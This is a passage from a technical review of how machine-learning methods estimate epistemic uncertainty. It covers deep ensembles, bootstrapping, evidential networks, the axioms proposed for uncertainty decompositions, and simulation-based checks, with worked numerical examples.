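All the members of a deep ensemble train on the same data. Someone with training set A can train one network with each of two seeds, get predictions of 1 and 3, and compute a variance of 1. Those two predictions contain no information about what networks trained on training set B would have predicted.

Jiménez and colleagues derive the general result from the variance split, in which the epistemic estimate is the variance of the members' means around their average. With D fixed and the seeds drawn at random, that average approaches f̄(D) as the ensemble grows, so the estimate approaches the variance over seeds for this one training set. The procedural term is the average of this variance over training sets, and the estimate omits the data term. A small ensemble lowers the estimate further if the calculation divides by the number of members M. The estimate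 is then on average (M − 1)/M of the variance over seeds, or four fifths for five members.

When training is deterministic, an ensemble trained on a single dataset misses all of the variation across datasets. For example, the average of ten observations varies from one dataset to another, but computing it repeatedly from the same ten numbers always gives the same answer. An ensemble of such averages would have an epistemic estimate of zero, and so would an ensemble of ordinary least-squares fits to the same data.

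The mismatch is worse when the prediction is the members' average, as it usually is. Huang and colleagues prove that the variance of an M-member average is the data variance plus 1/M of the procedural variance. Disagreement within a large ensemble therefore measures the procedural variance that averaging largely removes and omits the remaining data variance. In the example, averaging over seeds leaves a variance of 2.25, while the epistemic estimate is 1.

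Their simulations fit the formula well. They trained networks on 1,024 points from a smooth function of eight variables with almost no noise. The mean squared error, in units of 0.0001, was 8.5 for one network, 5.9 for the average of two and 3.8 for the average of five. With a constant part of 2.6 and a procedural part of 5.9 divided by the number of networks, the formula gives 8.5, 5.6 and 3.8.

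### What bootstrapping adds

The obvious remedy is to vary the training set too. Researchers usually can't draw fresh data, but they can imitate it with the bootstrap, introduced by Bradley Efron in 1979, which resamples the examples with replacement. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use it to compare the two kinds of variation in classifiers. They give each example a random positive weight instead of dropping some at random, so every network still trains on all the data.

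Their method trains a whole deep ensemble on each reweighted dataset. The bootstrap estimate is the entropy of the average over all the networks, minus the average entropy of single networks. Adding and subtracting one intermediate quantity, the average entropy of the per-dataset ensembles, splits the estimate in two:

- The resampling part is the entropy of the overall average minus the average entropy of the per-dataset ensembles.
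- The seed part is the average entropy of the per-dataset ensembles minus the average entropy of single networks.

The seed part is the variation an ordinary deep ensemble measures, but on reweighted data. On three of their four tasks, Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets and another 25 on the original data. On ImageNet they used 10 instead of 25. They fitted lines across the test points to compare the sizes of the estimates.

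| Task | Training examples | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble's estimate ÷ seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet (shrunk photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| AG News (news articles, 4 topics) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, benign or malignant) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The seed part was larger every time, and it stayed larger on CIFAR-10 when Jain and Bates cut the training set to 5% of its size (a ratio of 0.21) and when they used ordinary resampling (0.24). They suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. The table also indicates that a deep ensemble's estimate captures nearly 90% of the bootstrap total on CIFAR-10 but only about half on the skin lesions, where the training set is smallest and a missed warning could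 matter most.

Jain and Bates also prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow, and they present this as a theoretical justification for deep ensembles. The theorem assumes that the model is correct, that the data can identify its parameters, and that training finds the best-fitting parameters. Under those conditions every seed would lead to the same parameters, so the seed part would be zero and the estimate would consist entirely of the resampling part. The networks in the experiments showed the opposite. The theorem therefore can't explain why deep ensembles work in the cases where seeds matter most, and Jain and Bates acknowledge that its assumptions look tenuous for deep networks.

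Bootstrapping can only reuse examples already in the dataset. If ten tosses of a coin all land heads, every resample also contains ten heads, and the bootstrap estimate of the variance is zero. Similarly, if the dataset lacks some kind of input, so does every resample. In simulations where they could draw new datasets, Jiménez and colleagues found that bootstrapped ensembles underestimated the variance.

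The data part can come from noisy outcomes at an input or from having few training examples nearby, either of which can make predictions there unstable. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) adapts two classical estimators to deep networks to tell these causes apart.

### When disagreement collapses

Retraining is one standard for judging an ensemble. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a Bayesian standard, the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown facts that determine it. Most of the paper is about whether that quantity fits the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, but two of its theorems are about ensembles.

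Young's example has a hidden fair coin and two possible inputs. All the training data come from one input, where the labels don't depend on the coin. At the other input, the label is "yes" with probability 0.9 if the coin landed heads and 0.1 if it landed tails. The best prediction there is 0.5, and 0.368 nats of its uncertainty are epistemic, as in the earlier ensemble whose members gave 0.9 and 0.1. More training data from the first input would not change this figure.

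Theorem 5 makes three assumptions:

- The model class contains the best possible prediction given the data, and that prediction is the only one that minimises the expected loss.
- As training continues, networks with different seeds all approach this prediction.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all members agree.

Under these assumptions, disagreement goes to zero for every ensemble size, because all the networks approach the same prediction. The epistemic uncertainty, however, keeps its original value. This undermines the idea that ensemble members are samples from a posterior. About half of the posterior samples would be at 0.9 and half at 0.1, which gives the correct epistemic uncertainty estimate of 0.368. Training with log loss instead moves every member to 0.5.

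Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. After 10 training steps the epistemic estimate averaged 0.231 nats, and after 30,000 steps it averaged 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The early figure mostly reflected the random starting weights, so it was no more informative than the later one.

The assumptions suit networks that train on many simulated tasks and learn to predict from a whole dataset at once, but not the usual deep ensemble, which trains on a single dataset. Adding data variance would not help for the networks they do describe, because a fully trained network gives 0.5 at the second input regardless of its training set or seed. If the coin landed heads, the true probability is 0.9, and the entire excess risk of 0.368 nats is bias.

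### When disagreement reflects the starting weights

Theorem 6 covers the case where many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. It assumes noiseless outcomes and a linear model with more weights than training examples. The weights start at random values with mean zero and variance α². Gradient descent then runs in infinitesimal steps, without regularisation, until the model fits the data exactly.

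The smallest example has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 0) and outcome 2. Training moves the first weight to 2. The second weight has no effect on the training error, so it keeps its starting value. For the new input (0, 1), each member's prediction equals its second weight, so the variance across members is α². If the true second weight came from a prior with variance τ², the exact posterior variance at this input would be τ², because the data contain no information about that weight.

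The general formula has the same form. The ensemble's variance is α² times the squared length of the part of the new input that lies outside the directions spanned by the training inputs, and the posterior variance is τ² times the same squared length. The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the posterior variance. The ensemble understates epistemic uncertainty by a factor of 100 if its starting weights have a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, and overstates it by a factor of 100 if they have ten times the prior's standard deviation.

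With 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 members, Young found that the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, but it equalled the correct value only when α equalled τ. Practical ensembles fall between the cases the two theorems cover, because their designers tune the starting scale and stop training early.

Very wide networks behave much like the linear model. Huang and colleagues show that such a network ends up as its random starting function plus a correction fitted to the training data, so the starting function remains wherever the data do not constrain it. They remove the resulting procedural variance with one extra network, which has the same starting weights as the original but is trained on labels that are all zero. Away from the training data, this network outputs what remains of the starting function, and subtracting its output from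 the original prediction gives what an infinitely large ensemble would predict. In the simulation with eight variables, this reduced the error to 2.0, compared with 3.8 for the five-member ensemble. Combined with a form of the bootstrap that needs little computation, the correction also gives confidence intervals that account for data variance, using as few as four trained networks. With 16 variables and 512 training points, the intended 95% intervals contained the true value in 99 of 100 repeats. Intervals from Monte Carlo dropout were wider but contained it in only 86.

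Removing procedural variance can also remove disagreement that warns of missing knowledge. In the example with two weights, the correction would set the second weight to zero for every seed. All the members would then agree at the input (0, 1), although none of them had learned anything about that weight.

### Why evidential networks fare no better

An evidential network has no ensemble members whose disagreement could be measured, so its estimate of epistemic uncertainty depends on what the training loss rewards. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the usual losses do not reward accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty. A first-order predictor can learn probabilities from outcomes drawn from the true distribution, but no dataset contains draws from a true second-order distribution, because each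 input has only one true outcome distribution.

Many evidential methods draw predictions from the second-order distribution and minimise their average loss. Suppose the network puts half its weight on a "yes" probability of 0.9 and half on 0.5. If the outcome is "yes", the average log loss is 0.399, but putting all the weight on 0.7 gives a loss of 0.357. If the outcome is "no", the losses are 1.498 and 1.204. Concentrating the weight gives a lower loss either way, so the loss-minimising network always shows no epistemic uncertainty, whether it was trained on ten tosses of a coin or a million.

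Designers counter this with a penalty, weighted by an adjustable λ, for moving away from a spread-out distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that the network stays certain at every sample size if λ is too small, and cannot converge on the truth with any amount of data if λ is too large. They also computed the spread of the best second-order distribution for a fair coin, using an entropy that is 0 for complete certainty and 9.97 for a uniform distribution.

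| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

The spread shrinks with more tosses if λ is large enough, but λ determines its size throughout. At 100,000 tosses, a coin that landed heads 5% of the time gave almost the same figures as the fair coin. An exact posterior would be less than half as wide for that coin as for the fair one, because its outcomes vary less. These proofs cover the losses that researchers had proposed by 2022 and do not rule out a better one.

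Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extend the criticism to regression and counts in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They also analyse methods that average the predictions before computing the loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, that loss depends only on the average, so narrow and wide second-order distributions with an average of 0.7 give the same loss. When they trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, the spread of its second-order distribution varied widely from run to run.

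A penalty makes the runs more consistent. Jürgens and colleagues show that λ then fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training points, and the network can only distribute that total among them. They prove in their final theorem that for any source of data, there is some λ and some input at which the result differs from the spread that retraining would give. This is a weak result on its own because a different λ might do well, but in practice the loss provides no way to identify that λ.

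Evidential methods can nevertheless do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that this success comes despite poor uncertainty estimates. They suggest also accounting for uncertainty about the model itself, which improves the results but takes more computation.

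### Should a posterior measure variation across datasets?

Bayesians can reply to the point about data variance much as they do to the one about bias. A posterior conditions on the observed data, so on this view a method can be complete without including variation across datasets.

The objection is sound for an exact posterior, and in many simple problems the dispute has little practical effect. In the example of the halved average, the prior variance was 0.1 and the noise variance was 1. With n observations, the posterior variance is 1/(n + 10), and the variance of the posterior mean across datasets is n/(n + 10)². The variance across datasets is therefore n/(n + 10) times the posterior variance, which is half of it after 10 observations and 99% after 1,000.

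The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this. The posterior eventually has the same width as the spread of the best-fitting parameters across datasets if the model is correct and smooth, the data can identify its parameters, and the prior does not rule out the truth. Jain and Bates use this to approximate the epistemic estimate for a yes-or-no outcome as the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. This estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In a simulated logistic regression with two parameters, 100 posterior draws and 100 bootstrap fits gave very similar curves and epistemic estimates.

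Posterior variance and variance across datasets can differ when the model is wrong. If an analyst assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true value is 4, then after 1,000 observations and with a vague prior, the posterior variance of the mean is about 0.001, while the variance of the estimated mean across datasets is about 0.004. A bootstrap would give a value close to 0.004 because it uses the observed scatter.

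The objection also doesn't justify the methods people use on large networks. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their seeds, which are not draws from a posterior, and Young's two theorems show that ensembles fail the Bayesian standard. Jiménez and colleagues note that the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one trained solution, and variational inference often cover only one of the many regions of weights that fit the data.

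### Giving each member its own prior

Ensembles can come closer to a posterior if each member starts from a different prior guess and training keeps it tied to that guess. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proposed this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* because the bootstrap has no source of uncertainty apart from the observed data. They add a second network with fixed random weights to each member, and train the first so that the sum fits the data. Near the training examples, the trainable part can cancel the fixed part, but elsewhere the members' fixed parts still differ.

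For linear models, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this method produces exact posterior samples. The average of ten observations shows how. Each member draws a guess from the prior, which has variance 0.1, and adds fresh noise with variance 1 to every observation. It then minimises the squared distances to the noisy observations plus ten times the squared distance to its guess. The solution is

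(sum of the noisy observations + 10 × guess) / 20.

Across members, the ten noise terms contribute a variance of 10 and the guess contributes 100 × 0.1 = 10. Dividing their sum by 20² gives 20/400 = 0.05, which equals the posterior variance. If every member guessed zero, only the noise terms would vary, and the variance would be 0.025.

The prior must still have the right scale. If the random guesses are ten times too spread out, the ensemble will overestimate uncertainty wherever data are scarce, as it does with badly scaled starting weights in Theorem 6. But the scale is now an explicit assumption that people can examine, whereas in an ordinary ensemble it is a side effect of the training settings.

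For neural networks, the support is partly experimental. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that random prior functions significantly improved ensembles' joint predictions, which assign probabilities to the outcomes at several inputs together. Bootstrapping helped further when the signal-to-noise ratio varied across inputs.

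## Proofs that the formulas conflict with the definitions

Even if a method had no bias and its second-order distribution described exactly what someone ought to believe, its epistemic estimate could poorly match what people mean by epistemic uncertainty. Some researchers have shown this by checking the entropy formulas against properties that a measure of ignorance should have. Young instead checks them against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove.

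### Properties that a measure of ignorance should have

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) proposes six axioms for measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty computed from a second-order distribution.

- **A0.** None of the three measures is ever negative.
- **A1.** Epistemic uncertainty is zero if all the weight is on one prediction.
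- **A2.** Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the second-order distribution is uniform, so that every possible prediction is equally likely.
- **A3.** Spreading the distribution out around the same mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. A strict version requires both to rise.
- **A4.** Moving the distribution towards "all outcomes are equally likely", without changing its shape, never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty.
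- **A5.** Moving the distribution anywhere, without changing its shape, leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Mutual information, the usual epistemic estimate, breaks A2 and A5. The failure of A2 is easiest to see with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, each value equally likely. The average prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy over all the biases. The integral of −θ log θ from 0 to 1 is 1/4, and the other outcome contributes the same amount, so the average is 1/2. The split is therefore

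0.693 = 0.5 + 0.193.

Statisticians often use the uniform distribution to represent complete ignorance, but here the formula assigns 72% of the uncertainty to chance. Now take a coin that certainly has the same face on both sides, although nobody knows which face. Half the weight is on a bias of 0 and half on a bias of 1. Each candidate prediction is certain, so the average entropy is zero and the split is

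0.693 = 0 + 0.693.

The second coin gets the highest epistemic estimate possible for a yes-or-no outcome, even though more is known about it than about the first.

Both figures are correct as mutual information, because one toss reveals everything about the two-faced coin but little about the other. Wimmer and colleagues accept this, and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between candidate predictions more than it measures ignorance. The figures are also correct as expected excess risk. A forecaster who announces 0.5 loses 0.193 nats on average by not knowing the first coin's bias, and 0.693 by not knowing which face the two-faced coin has. A2 is therefore a good test for measures of ignorance, but a bad one for measures of the excess risk that ignorance causes.

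A2 also conflicts with the strict version of A3, so no measure can satisfy both. Replacing each bias θ in the uniform distribution with 1 (with probability θ) or 0 (with probability 1 − θ) keeps the mean, spreads out the weight, and produces the two-faced coin. Strict A3 therefore requires the two-faced coin to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, which A2 rules out.

Wimmer and colleagues also claimed that mutual information breaks A3, but Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* that this was a mistake. Spreading a distribution around the same mean leaves the total entropy unchanged but lowers the average entropy, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must rise. Wimmer and colleagues' example moves from equal probabilities on 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform distribution,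 which changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) still repeat the claim in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* when explaining why they use variance to measure uncertainty in language models.

The remaining objection is to the assumption that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to total uncertainty. Before a learner has seen any data, ideal measures of epistemic and total uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, nothing is left for the aleatoric part, however noisy the outcome is. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the noise. Mutual information avoids this contradiction only because its initial value is too low, 0.193 in the coin example, and the rest of the learner's ignorance is then counted as aleatoric. This also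 happened in their experiments, where a ten-member ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell from 0.71 to 0.05 (on a scale where 1 is the maximum) as the training set grew from 1% to 100% of CIFAR-10, although the images were no less ambiguous.

### Variance in place of entropy

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, replied to these objections with new measures. They treat a problem with K classes as K yes-or-no questions, one for each label, and pick a proper scoring rule for each question. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss available to someone who knows only the second-order distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss of someone who also learns the true probability, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. With log loss this gives entropies again. With squared error it gives variances:

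variance of the outcome = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the table compares the ordinary entropy split with the variance measures, each summed over the two labels to give an overall figure.

| Second-order distribution | Entropy: aleatoric + epistemic (nats) | Variance: aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.500 + 0.193 | 0.333 + 0.167 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 0 + 0.693 | 0 + 0.500 |
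| Half on 0.4, half on 0.6 | 0.673 + 0.020 | 0.480 + 0.020 |
| Half on 0.8, half on 1.0 | 0.250 + 0.075 | 0.160 + 0.020 |

In the last two rows, both distributions have candidates 0.2 apart. The variance measure gives them the same epistemic uncertainty, as A5 requires, but the entropy measure gives one nearly four times as much as the other. Sale and colleagues prove that the variance measures satisfy every axiom on the list except A2, which holds only for total uncertainty. The variance measure still gives the uniform distribution a third as much epistemic uncertainty as the two-faced coin.

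Whether A5 is desirable depends on the loss. Under log loss, a given error adds more loss near certainty than near even odds, so the same disagreement adds more loss at 0.9 than at 0.5. For a small spread, any epistemic estimate built from a proper scoring rule is roughly half the variance times the curvature of the convex function F behind the rule. A shift leaves this estimate unchanged everywhere, as A5 requires, only if the curvature is constant, which makes F quadratic and the loss a form of squared error. A5 is therefore close to a preference for squared error. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the entropy and variance splits are the same law of total variance under different losses, and argue that uncertainty measures should follow from the choice of model and loss instead of from axioms.

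Label-wise measures can show a doctor which diagnosis is in doubt. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on body scans from 1,014 people, some of whom had lymphoma, melanoma or lung cancer. For one scan, the epistemic estimate was negligible for melanoma but high for the other two cancers, so a specialist would know which kinds of scan to label next. As overall scores, the variance measures performed about as well as mutual information. In four tests of whether a five-member ensemble could detect unfamiliar images, the variance measure scored 0.882, 0.959, 0.761 and 0.999, and mutual information scored 0.895, 0.969, 0.760 and 0.998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A measure can evidently break an axiom and still rank images well. The variance measures satisfy the axioms but still omit bias, because they too depend only on what the ensemble members predict.

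### Outcomes without an upper limit

Regression needs different axioms, because no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range of numbers. *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) keeps the requirements about non-negative values, spreads and shifts, but replaces the uniform distribution with one of infinite variance. It also requires aleatoric uncertainty to rise with the predicted noise variance, and epistemic uncertainty to be zero only if the second-order distribution is a single point.

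Entropy fails the most basic of these tests because it can be negative. The entropy of a normal distribution with variance σ² is ½ log(2πeσ²), which is negative whenever σ² is below about 0.059, so its sign can depend on the units. If a model estimates depth with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the aleatoric estimate is −0.88 nats when depth is measured in metres and 3.72 nats when it is measured in centimetres.

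Bülte and colleagues note that the epistemic part of the variance split depends only on the members' means. If two members both predict a mean of 0, but one predicts a noise variance of 1 and the other 9, the epistemic estimate is 0 and the aleatoric estimate is 5, even though the members disagree about how widely outcomes will vary. This breaks the axiom that epistemic uncertainty is zero only when all members make the same prediction. The omission doesn't matter to someone who needs only the average outcome, but an engineer who needs to know how bad the worst case could be would want the estimate to reflect that disagreement.

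### Values that no finite ensemble can reach

The examples so far allow any second-order distribution, but a deep ensemble has only a few members, which restricts the estimates further. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues worked out which pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values an ensemble of N members can produce.

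If the aleatoric estimate is zero, every ensemble member is certain. With five members and two classes, the members can then vote 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic estimate must be 0, 0.500 or 0.673. Any value in between requires at least one member to be unsure, which makes the aleatoric estimate positive.

This matters most when the ensemble's average prediction is confident. Suppose that average is 0.98 for "yes", which gives a total uncertainty of 0.098 nats. Across five members, the probabilities of "no" must add up to 0.1. Entropy is concave, so the average entropy is lowest when one member gives "no" a probability of 0.1 and the other four give it 0. The aleatoric estimate is therefore at least H(0.1)/5 = 0.065 nats, which leaves at most 0.033, about a third of the total, for the epistemic estimate. With 50 members, 49 could give "no" a probability of 0 and one could give it 1, and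 all 0.098 nats would be epistemic.

Christensen and colleagues show that the boundary of the unattainable region extends only to an aleatoric value of log(2)/N, which is 0.139 for five members and 0.014 for fifty. They prove the exact shape of the boundary for two classes and conjecture it for more, with support from simulations.

Several researchers have reported that epistemic estimates shrink as networks grow, even when the training data remain limited. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, and for highly confident predictions, a small ensemble's aleatoric estimate must exceed its epistemic estimate. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to around 20%. Larger ensembles had a higher epistemic share.

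Christensen and colleagues say that the boundary is only part of the explanation. It limits how much disagreement a small ensemble can show, but it does not explain why large networks agree. As one possible explanation, they cite Andreas Kirsch's idea that a large network may act as an ensemble internally, so that separately trained copies have already averaged away much of their difference. Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average, whatever the size of the networks. Not all of the shrinkage is an error, since the larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar images.

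### Uncertainty that more training data never removes

Kendall and Gal popularised the definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data would explain away. Young proves that this definition is inconsistent with the formula. The proof uses the earlier hidden-coin example, in which all the training data come from one region and the query lies in another. This time there is no noise, so the label in the query's region is "yes" if the hidden coin landed heads and "no" if it landed tails.

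Theorem 1 describes what happens as training data accumulate:

- The mutual information between the hidden coin and the query's label is log 2 at every sample size, because the training labels contain no information about the coin.
- The aleatoric part is zero at every sample size, because anyone who knew the coin would know the label.
- A single label from the query's region reveals the coin, and the mutual information drops to zero.

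A bank that has repayment records only for the applicants it approved is in a similar position. It may learn little about the applicants it rejects from another million such records, but it would learn a lot by lending to a few of them.

Theorem 2 gives rates for the earlier, noisy version. One label from the query's region lowers the mutual information from 0.368 nats to 0.146 on average, and after ten labels it is at most 0.006. Young also considers training sets with a few examples from the query's region, where the effect can still occur. If one in 10,000 examples comes from that region, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 7,500 examples.

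Theorem 3 follows almost at once. It concerns two claims that researchers commonly hold together:

- (M) Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information term.
- (D) Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

In the noiseless example, all the uncertainty is epistemic under M, but none of it is epistemic under D because training data never reduce it. If all uncertainty must be either epistemic or aleatoric, D implies that this uncertainty is aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero. No classification can therefore satisfy both M and D.

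Young's solution divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden facts. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source. The division is useful because a single epistemic number doesn't distinguish the need for more data from the need for different data.

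### What one observation is worth

Theorem 4 gives the exact amount by which a new observation Z reduces the mutual information between a hidden fact J and the target outcome Y. Write I(J; Y) for that mutual information, and I(J; Y | Z) for its average value once Z is known. The information that Y and Z together provide about J is the same whichever comes first:

I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y) = I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z).

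Rearranging gives

I(J; Y) − I(J; Y | Z) = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y).

The left-hand side is the reduction. The right-hand side is the information Z gives about the hidden fact, minus the information Z would still give about it to someone who already knew the target outcome. In the noisy example, a label from the query's region gives 0.368 nats of information about the coin, but it would still give 0.146 nats to someone who knew the query's label, so the reduction is 0.222 nats. Active learning rules that maximise only I(J; Z) can therefore choose an observation that gives a lot of information about the hidden fact but does little to improve the prediction in question.

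The right-hand side can be negative, so an observation can increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose J and Y are the results of two fair coin tosses, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, J and Y are independent, so their mutual information is zero. After the report, J determines Y, and the mutual information is log 2. Young also gives an example with smooth random curves, in which the hidden fact is how strongly the curve is amplified outside the training range. As the number of training points grew from 2 to 32, the mutual information rose at every step, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.

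Young's abstract says that data of this kind "generically" increase such uncertainty, but an increase is possible only if the new observation and the target are still related after J is known. In the example with the curves, J is only the amplification, so the formula counts uncertainty about the curve itself as aleatoric. More data shrink that part by more than they add to the epistemic part, so the total still falls on average. If J contained everything that the observations and the target have in common, as in the example with two regions, more data would not change the aleatoric part and could never raise the epistemic part on average.

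### Reducible by some data

The obvious way to remove the contradiction is to weaken D so that epistemic uncertainty need only be reducible in principle, by some data. Most practitioners would probably describe it this way. Young's hidden coin then counts as epistemic because one label from the right region reveals it.

Young replies that this gives up the original definition, because whether an uncertainty is reducible now depends on which data someone can collect. If the data are unrestricted, the hidden fact can be observed directly, so all of the mutual information is reducible and D only restates M. Any restriction on the data has to be stated. Alamri and colleagues describe a measure that does this, the expected uncertainty reduction, which is the average fall in uncertainty from specified new data.

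Young also argues that researchers still rely on the strong version of D in practice, even if nobody defends it. They often validate an epistemic estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. In the example with two regions, that test would count against a correct estimate. At least one well-known evidential method for regression has the shrinkage built into its formula. A model that predicts 0.5 for the query would pass any calibration check, because "yes" is the right answer half the time over repeated versions of the problem.

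Young also criticises active learning, but the argument is weaker there because the standard procedure is to label the uncertain input itself. In Young's example, one label from the query's region removes the uncertainty, so the weakened definition works well as long as someone can obtain that label. A system would waste its budget if it responded to a high estimate outside the training region by collecting more data inside it.

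### The boundary depends on the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's older argument that the division depends on the model and the modeller applies especially strongly here. Suppose a second analyst sees the same training data but believes that every label in the query's region is a fresh toss of a fair coin. Both analysts predict 0.5 and fit the training data equally well, but Young's analyst counts all 0.693 nats as epistemic, while the second counts them all as aleatoric. No amount of data from the training region could show who is right, so the split is an assumption of the model until labels from the query's region are available. Two such labels would help, because they always match under the hidden coin but match only half the time under fresh tosses.

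In an ICLR blog post, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) work through paradoxes of reducibility informally, and Alamri and colleagues cite the post as casting doubt on whether the aleatoric-epistemic division means anything. The meanings given so far already conflict, and the table applies three of them to cases where the prediction is always 0.5.

| Case | Mutual information (nats) | Removed by more data of the same kind | Excess risk of predicting 0.5 |
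|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin, before any tosses, with a uniform belief about its bias | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Young's noiseless query | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A true probability of 0.9, and a model that can only predict 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |

No two columns agree in every row. In the fair coin example, a person can be ignorant and still make a perfect prediction. The members of an ensemble can also agree completely and be wrong, as the rigid model shows.

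Uncertainty about the model's weights is a further meaning, and it differs from all three. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) points out that epistemic uncertainty is usually expected to vanish with more data, which assumes that data can identify the weights. In large networks, many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the data establish that the output is six times the input, the weights could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6. A Bayesian posterior over the weights would never narrow to a single pair, however much data arrived, yet its predictions would be exact and the mutual information between the weights and the outcome would be zero. Young calls this the dual of the hidden coin, because here the uncertainty that data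 never remove has no effect on any prediction, whereas the hidden coin decides the answer to the query.

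## Simulations in which the true noise is known

The proofs and worked examples show that the estimates can be wrong, and often in which direction, but not how far off they are for the networks people train. Most datasets can't show this either. A photograph usually has one label and a taxi ride has one duration, so nobody knows the underlying probabilities needed to compute a model's bias or check its noise estimate.

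Researchers therefore tend to test epistemic estimates indirectly, for instance by checking whether unfamiliar images get high values. Paplhám and colleagues found that these tests disagree, and that a method near the top of one ranking can be near the bottom of another. They also show that the tests would disagree even if the estimates were perfect, because each task calls for a different score. In the first version of *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that only simulations can establish whether an epistemic estimate is correct. In a simulation, researchers write the formula that generates the data, so they know the noise exactly. They can also draw as many new training sets as their computing resources allow, and so measure bias and variance separately.

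### The reference distribution

Knowing the true distribution is not enough to judge an epistemic estimate, because the estimate describes a spread of predictions and the truth is a single distribution. Jürgens and colleagues proposed comparing the estimate with a reference distribution, the spread of first-order predictions that would result from training on fresh datasets of the same size. If a third of these datasets led to a predicted "yes" probability above 0.8 for some input, the reference distribution for that input would have a third of its weight above 0.8.

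They first used it to test evidential networks. In their simulation, the true probability of "yes" rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back to 0.5 as the input went from 0 to 0.5. They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh datasets and compared the spread of its predictions with the second-order distribution that an evidential network produced from one dataset. The two distributions were far apart for all six penalty weights λ they tried between 0 and 0.5, both where there were training data and where there were none.

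That definition assumes that training always finds the best fit to the data, but Jürgens and colleagues note that real training adds its own randomness. Jiménez and colleagues include this randomness with a five-step procedure that varies both the seed and the dataset.

1. Draw 20 training sets from the known formula.
2. Train 10 networks with different random starting weights on each training set, which makes 200 networks.
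3. At each test input, compute the variance among the 10 networks that share a training set, and average it over the 20 sets. This is the procedural variance.
4. Average the predictions of each group of 10, and compute the variance of the 20 averages. This is the data variance.
5. Compare the average of all 200 predictions with the true mean. The difference is the bias.

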